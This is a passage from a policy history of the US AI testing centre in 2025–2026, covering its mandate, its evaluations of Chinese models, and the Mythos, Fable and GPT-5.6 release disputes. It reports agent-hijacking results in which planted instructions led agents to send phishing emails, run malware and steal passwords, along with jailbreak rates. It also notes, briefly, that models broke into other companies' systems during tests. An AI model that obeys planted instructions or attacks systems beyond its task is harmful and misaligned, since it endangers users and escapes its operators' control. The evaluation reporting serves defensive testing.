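Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favours misuse over loss of control, because testers can show that a model breaks into a computer but can't easily show that a future model would escape its developer's control. In 2024 the American testers had measured how well Claude could improve machine-learning models, a skill that matters if AI starts to build its successors. Nothing on the new list resembles that test, although the words "such as" don't rule it out.

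The centre's work with security agencies mostly continued the institute's. Lutnick named the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, which already sat on the institute's TRAINS Taskforce, and added the White House science office and the whole intelligence community. The centre was to develop evaluation methods with them and to "conduct evaluations and assessments". Lutnick did not mention the classified evaluations that Biden had wanted the institute to work on with the NSA, but this wording is broad enough to cover them.

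The work on adversaries gave the centre a role close to intelligence analysis. It was to judge how capable foreign AI systems are, who is adopting them and how the international competition stands. It was also to search those systems for backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get in or take control. Lutnick wanted the centre to collaborate with other Commerce Department bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Officials considering restrictions on trade with China could therefore have access to the centre's findings.

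The last of the centre's assigned tasks was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. This task makes the centre an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. Britain had kept its institute's testing separate from the job of finding uses for AI in the public sector, but Lutnick made his centre responsible for both testing and promotion. NIST still listed the task in almost the same words after the second renaming, in 2026.

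Besides the words "safety" and "pre-deployment", the statement omits the international network of institutes and any harm to the public that does not bear on security. Lutnick announced no new powers or money. A week later NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, confirmed in a presentation to the agency's advisory committee that the centre would stay inside NIST (NIST, 2025). It therefore remained a civilian body.

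### What the AI Action Plan assigned to the centre

On 23 July the White House published its strategy for AI, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. It includes more than a dozen recommended actions for the centre, far more than an agency marked for closure in February could have expected. The main ones were:

- to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks
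- to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate"
- to help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- to work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), on control, and on resistance to attack
- to help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders
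- to help set technical standards for high-security data centres that military and intelligence agencies will use
- to publish guidelines with which other federal agencies can run their own evaluations

The plan brought back some research on control, which Lutnick had not mentioned, but this research was meant to make military use easier. The White House argued that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and in other work "where lives are at stake", and that better interpretability would let the government use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. British researchers had studied control because they feared that AI might work against its users. The two countries' experiments may still turn out much the same, and a general has good reason to want a model that behaves predictably.

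LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, welcomed the plan's work on interpretability and its reliance on the centre for standards. It also wrote that the government needs "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against the worst risks. The White House dealt with personnel by asking agencies to recruit leading researchers, but it did not give the centre authority over developers.

The plan's chapter on the armed forces is the most relevant to a war, and it gave the centre no role. The White House wanted the military to "aggressively adopt AI". It proposed that the Defense Department build its own virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems and list tasks to automate. It also proposed agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency, so that the department could make full use of AI in "a significant conflict". Elsewhere in the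 plan, the department was to keep refining its rules on responsible AI with NIST, and the centre was to advise on an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies.

So the centre could influence how the military tests AI, through guidelines and standards, without testing any military system itself. Britain's arrangement in 2025 was much the same, with the Ministry of Defence checking its own AI. The plan did not require the centre's permission to skip its guidelines, so a Pentagon official who found them too slow in an emergency would not have needed to ask. The standards for data centres, however, would help the military use AI sooner and on more sensitive data.

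### The evaluations of Chinese models

On 30 September the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek, its first under the plan. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously published a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with American frontier models. The centre tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

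The most worrying results concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, hoping the agent will obey them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents running on American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

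The centre also reported that one American model, GPT-5-mini, delivered similar performance to the best DeepSeek model at an average of 35% less cost. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Still, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

In December the centre followed with Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release and a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. NIST set the scores side by side, as percentages of tasks solved:

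| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

Kimi's censorship depended on the language of the question. The model went along with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. It also had few users, with a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek R1. Unfortunately, the Kimi report gives no results for hijacking or jailbreaks, which were the most useful part of the DeepSeek study.

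Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is fair for hacking, where GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many Cybench tasks as V3.1, but exaggerated for science, where V3.1 scored slightly above Opus 4. Kimi soon beat every American model in the table at mathematics. Tom's Hardware also pointed out that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the same week the comparison appeared.

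Politicians used the report immediately. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that it should increase support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "political hit piece" and protectionism presented as security research. Hartford makes uncensored AI models, so has a stake in the argument, but several of the complaints are specific enough to check. The centre reported no backdoor, spyware or theft of data in DeepSeek's models. It tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias. Some of its benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests. People who run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers send nothing to China, unlike people who use the company's app.

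These complaints weaken Lutnick's rhetoric and the findings on propaganda much more than the findings on security. An agent running on someone's own computer can still read a malicious email and hand over the owner's passwords, whether or not DeepSeek learns of it. Hartford concedes that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to the company's lower spending on safety training. That may well be the cause, but it doesn't make the models safer to use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek* reports that researchers at Cisco had also found that DeepSeek "failed to block a single harmful prompt", while competing models blocked most of them. The centre's motives can't explain Cisco's result, which came from a separate group of testers.

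Hartford also objected that the centre had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, which might have done just as badly. This is only partly right, because the centre did include gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model. But comparing more open models would have shown buyers whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek or common to open models.

The 8% figure for American models also needs some caution, because it measures how often one common jailbreak worked. A year earlier, the centre's own testers had got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. The DeepSeek report showed only that this jailbreak worked much less often on American models than on DeepSeek's, but a reader could easily conclude that American models are safe.

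The trade motive probably affected the choice of subject more than the scores. The White House asked for published research on Chinese propaganda, and the centre produced it. There is no sign that the centre altered its scores to favour American models. It reported Kimi's win in mathematics, and in a 2026 evaluation NIST listed DeepSeek V4 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on at least three tests.

### Continuity or a change of purpose

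Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for more NIST funding, welcomed the June announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, described it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson pointed to the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. The group added that NIST's work on evaluating AI had begun in Trump's first term.

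Carvao disagreed, and more strongly over time. The day after the announcement, he saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". By July, in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, written with Mizuki Yashiro and Shaurya Jeloka, he saw a "pivot between two competing visions for AI governance". The pivot was from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to a vision that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

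Carson's account of the daily work is more accurate. The centre stayed in NIST, dealt with companies through voluntary agreements, and tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, just as Biden's memorandum had intended. Carvao describes the old institute too favourably. The TRAINS Taskforce already existed partly to keep America ahead, and the access agreements provided little public accountability because they did not require publication. Carson also had a practical reason to stress continuity, since he wanted Congress to give the centre "sufficient resources and authority", and it is easier to ask for money for a body that both parties like.

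But Carvao is right that the purpose changed, and the purpose matters more for how the centre would behave under pressure. From June 2025 the centre had to defend American companies against foreign regulators and report on whether America was winning, neither of which the institute had to do in 2024. It could still tell an American developer in private that its model was dangerous. Publishing that finding was its main way of slowing anyone down, but this would have been harder than before, because it would have given foreign regulators an argument and embarrassed an industry that the centre was supposed to help win.

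## American testing of new models moves toward the security agencies, April–August 2026

For its first fifteen months, the Trump administration treated testing American models mostly as a service to their developers. Between April and August 2026, it forced one developer's best models off the market, asked another to hold back a model, and put the NSA in charge of deciding which models need special handling. The American centre signed agreements with more companies than ever and tested the models in both disputes, but the White House, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the NSA made the decisions.

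### Claude Mythos and the May agreements

American policy changed because one model was skilled at hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software that human experts had searched for decades, and combine several of them into a working attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it to 12 American technology and finance companies, and later to about 40 more, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

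Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the government's response, largely because officials feared attacks on the financial system. Officials were soon helping to choose Anthropic's customers. The company sent them a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Herrera and Nolan's summary of Washington Post reporting. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next launch in June.

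Like Anthropic, OpenAI had such a model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and its release added to the worry in Washington, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

On 5 May the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre would test models before and after release, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the British testers had asked for such versions in 2024.

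Lutnick had left the word "pre-deployment" out of the centre's task list in June 2025, and the May announcement put it back. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, far more than it has published, including some of unreleased models. So its access to models, patchy at the end of 2024, had become good. Its power over releases had not changed, and a month later Trump gave the most important new testing job to someone else.

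### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June after weeks of delay. Much of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3 sets up a multi-step process for frontier models.

Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically for the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good. Officials may share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The process covers only cyber capabilities, and Section 3 has nothing on biological weapons or loss of control.

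A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its abilities exceed a certain threshold. The Director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense Department officials. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the Director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Either way, the NSA will in practice decide most cases, because it helps write the test and sets the threshold.

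**Early access.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order's text, this period runs until the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Public release comes later, and the order sets no date for it. Thirty days would be enough for the automated and manual tests that the British institute was piloting in 2024, but tight for a human uplift study.

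The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's first customers for Mythos were meant to do. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. So the process is partly a filter and partly a way to get powerful models to defenders quickly.

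**The disclaimer.** Nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

NIST has a small part in all this, and the order never names the American centre.

| Task under the order | Who leads or decides | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Determine what counts as "covered" | Director of the NSA | Not on the list of those consulted |
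| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Choose trusted partners | Developers and the federal government | Not specified |
| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | None |

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also noted that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST, makes the final determination. This weakens the independence that the centre had partly provided. The NSA uses frontier models itself, and was running the latest version of Mythos that June, so the agency that decides which models are dangerous also wants to use them. But it knows far more about hacking than NIST does, which is presumably why Trump chose it.

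Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers can opt out of most of the system but not out of the NSA's oversight. That is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can use and test. Before release, however, the agency needs the developer to hand the model over, and the order provides no way to compel it. The Congressional Research Service listed this among the order's gaps, along with the risk that officials define "covered" too narrowly or have too little time to find the dangers. It also noted that the order came with no new money and that a government store of model secrets would attract spies.

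The website Your AI Reference (2026), crediting the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that a draft from May gave the government a longer review of 90 days, and that the White House pulled it over fears that it would hurt American companies competing with China. This report is second-hand and from a minor source, but it fits with Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which attributed the delay in signing to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be. The final version gave those who wanted a lighter process a shorter review and the disclaimer, but it still gave those who wanted a stricter one testing by the security agencies.

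### Memorandum 11 and the agencies that use AI

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed a national security memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told them to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gave them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that security staff would no longer have worse models than the public, and gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

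The memorandum also has a passage on assurance. Systems that the agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the definitions are short:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, "without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness means that performance holds up in varied circumstances, including ones the designers did not intend.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
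- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

These requirements would bar every current frontier model from the armed forces if read strictly, since none performs without failure, and almost none if read loosely. The memorandum contains no scores or error rates, so the effect depends on who writes the tests. Trump gave that job to the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to the White House. The planned "AI test range" for national security also went to officials outside the American centre. A year earlier, the AI Action Plan had given the centre a part in writing such guidelines and standards.

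The public text of the memorandum gives the centre no task and does not mention it or NIST. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, not including the commerce secretary. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could include a task for the centre.

Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden memorandum of October 2024 that had assigned the centre its safety testing and its classified work with the NSA. The centre kept its TRAINS Taskforce, which had been based on the memorandum. It could also continue the testing and classified work under Lutnick's instructions and its agreements with companies, but the Pentagon gives less weight to a commerce secretary's instructions than to a president's.

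Some of the new assignments overlap with the centre's existing work. Lutnick had made the centre industry's main contact in government and had told it to assess foreign models. The NSA was now to form partnerships with AI companies through its AI Security Center, which could include joint red-team exercises, and the Director of National Intelligence was to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI. Trump asked agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

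Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first. That is broadly right, but the assurance passage also sets substantive requirements, some of them aimed at the companies. Agencies must ensure that no vendor can disable or degrade a system that soldiers depend on, or prevent them from using it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude had already drawn attention to this issue. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency grants a waiver of up to a year. A developer that wanted to restrain military use of its model would therefore risk losing its government business.

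### The export-control order on Anthropic's models

A week after Trump promised security staff that their AI tools would be available "when they matter most", his commerce secretary caused the NSA to lose one of its tools.

Anthropic released two versions of the same new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to vetted Glasswing partners. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection.

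Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They referred him to Bessent, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning. Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered its findings. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for them.

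At 1 p.m. on 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched the models off for everyone, including allied governments. Nextgov reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) that the NSA also lost access.

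Little evidence for the order has been published. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the problem only verbally. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it.

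Anthropic had a stake in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, agreed that the government's response was disproportionate, because the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Officials may have known more, as Semafor reported that they suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not find out why they suspected this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

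In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, whether the American centre's tests had played a part in the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler testified that the order rested on an evaluation of risk and not on a phone call, and pointed to the centre as the part of the department that assesses models. He did not claim that the centre had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out, which it would have had about a day to do. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said that none was required. Most likely, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House acted on Amazon's report, with the NSA already in favour of controls, and any detailed testing came afterwards.

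The centre had a clearer role in ending the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the order.

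On 26 June Lutnick restored about 100 organisations' access to Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. While its best models were restricted, Anthropic agreed to much of what the executive order had invited companies to do voluntarily.

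### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. In late June, the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI believed that the model's strongest version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and rated it below the "critical" level in its own safety rules.

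Around 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but objected to it as a long-term default because it kept good tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

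This time the centre's work clearly came before the outcome. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the centre ran additional tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the "green light", and the company announced a public launch for 9 July, less than two weeks after the limited release. No public record shows what the centre found or how much its findings affected the decision. Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved the model", in a source's words, and the centre was one of those parts.

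A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

### The framework nobody outside may read

The executive order's deadline for the benchmark and the voluntary framework was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day.

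The timing was awkward for the companies because Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed in the previous days that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Neither incident involved a criminal or a foreign spy. A benchmark of hacking ability would not by itself show whether a model will attack the wrong target.

The administration did not publish the framework, and several senators wrote to ask for information about it. It was still secret on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark questions secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the rules secret. A developer that has not seen the framework cannot know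 what the government expects of it, and Congress cannot judge whether officials are following their own procedure.

### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner had already made the fullest case that the government is in effect licensing models, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the secret framework, the export controls and the handling of GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing, though no single step does. In his account, the government decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a power to restrict models temporarily under open rules, with disclosure and court review. He worries that under secret rules, a president could abuse the system by making one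 political party a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the other.

The order's text counts against Conner, but less than the White House suggested. The disclaimer means only that section 3 does not authorise a licensing requirement, and it does not forbid one under another law. Section 5 preserves departments' existing powers and gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic used export-control law, so it did not breach the order, which Trump had signed ten days earlier.

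Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground" under export-control law, since Congress never designed those powers for models that people use over the internet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues more narrowly that the letter controlled the models themselves, although foreign users receive only a model's answers. The bureau has also said that potential access does not count as a release.

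Officials' statements support Conner's view better than the order does. The day after the letter, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July a congressman asked Kessler what would compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A scheme that penalises companies for staying out is not voluntary in the ordinary sense. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement. Within weeks, a term the order had used for a voluntary arrangement was therefore part of a compulsory one.

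Conner's description is accurate enough for the few companies with models at this level, since none of them could sensibly plan a launch on the assumption that the White House has no say. But the government has never formally refused a release under the framework, and OpenAI got its wide launch quickly. Two cases in one month, both before the framework existed, are also a small sample from which to infer a system, and they may have been improvised.

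In some ways this arrangement is worse for companies than licensing. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and can usually rely on the licence once it is granted. Anthropic told the government about Fable 5 in advance, had government testers examine the safeguards, and launched without objection, but lost the model three days later.

In 2024 a developer could ignore the American centre's findings. The centre's testers got past Claude's safeguards, and the model still went on sale. By July 2026 the centre's own department had shown that it would stop a release, so a bad result might now have consequences. Lutnick can act without such a result or ignore one, and in June he probably acted without one. The export control he used only restricts which foreigners may have a model, and gives the centre no means of keeping an unreliable model from the American armed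 forces.

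## Who runs the American centre and what it produces, June–December 2026

In June 2026, while the American centre was testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, it lost much of its freedom to tell the public what it found. It kept publishing about Chinese models and testing methods. By November it had no permanent director, the White House was taking over its management, and Trump had asked the country's intelligence chief to coordinate AI policy.

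### The order to stop publishing

In *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Wall Street Journal, 9 June), Amrith Ramkumar reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Trump had signed the order a week earlier. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

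The sources also described a dispute over who should do the testing. The Journal called the executive order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The pause may have been partly a result of this dispute. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", but did not confirm or deny the instruction.

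Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to the report on 26 June by writing to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's new role but asked both men to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the centre's public tests of Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

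It is unclear how long the pause was meant to last. A natural time to lift it would have been 3 August, when the White House said it had finalised the tests the order called for. Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the centre as having "stopped publishing its research", which is not literally true because the centre had published two model assessments in July.

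### Reports on Chinese models

The first of these was on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre finished its tests on 8 July and published the results on 17 July in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026). It judged that when it was released, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and it was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old.

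The testers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own rented servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests. They reached the American models through cloud services, with some safeguards switched off. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | Not tested |
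| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 |

In ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, a model rewrites a tool in a different programming language.

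GLM-5.2 was close to the American models in science and mathematics but far behind them in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on one of the centre's own software tests it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Hartford had objected to the centre's private tests in 2025, but this one was a useful check on a developer's claims.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks they gave it, which involve building attacks without any stated bad intent. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

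The testers tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When they used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. DeepSeek had poor results in 2025, but these results suggest that open models need not be easy to hijack. However, anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove all its refusals, so the misuse scores measure only how safe the unmodified model is.

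On 23 July the centre and the British institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It came out a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The timing was useful because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. In the assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

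The two bodies also used a practice target called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They noted that the simulation has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

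### Results on American models

The centre appears to have published no report devoted to an American model since 9 June. But its best-known reports of 2025 were also about Chinese models, so the pause reinforced an existing imbalance.

The centre did not keep all results on American models secret either. Its GLM-5.2 report, published five weeks after the Journal's story, gives hacking scores for Mythos Preview, the model whose abilities had first alarmed the government. So officials either allowed American scores as comparisons or applied the instruction loosely. The written findings of the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, give only averages for "the most cyber-capable" American models, without naming them. This might reflect a stricter rule, but it might equally reflect British practice, since the British institute had withheld the names of models it tested in 2024.

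The centre's decision to publish detailed reports on Chinese models fits its task of measuring China against America at least as well as it fits a concern about security. Would-be attackers can learn from the GLM-5.2 report that a free model will build exploits without refusing, so fear of misuse does not fully explain why the centre published it. Criminals could find this out for themselves, though, and companies deciding whether to use the model need the warning. American companies give the centre unreleased models and confidential details, which is a good reason to withhold some results, but people who use American models need warnings too.

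Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models and is one of the centre's partners, was able to publish more freely. On 28 October it released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. The two had been partners since February 2025. The government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts selected 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds, where the same knowledge could be used for good or bad purposes. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on plainly harmful requests.

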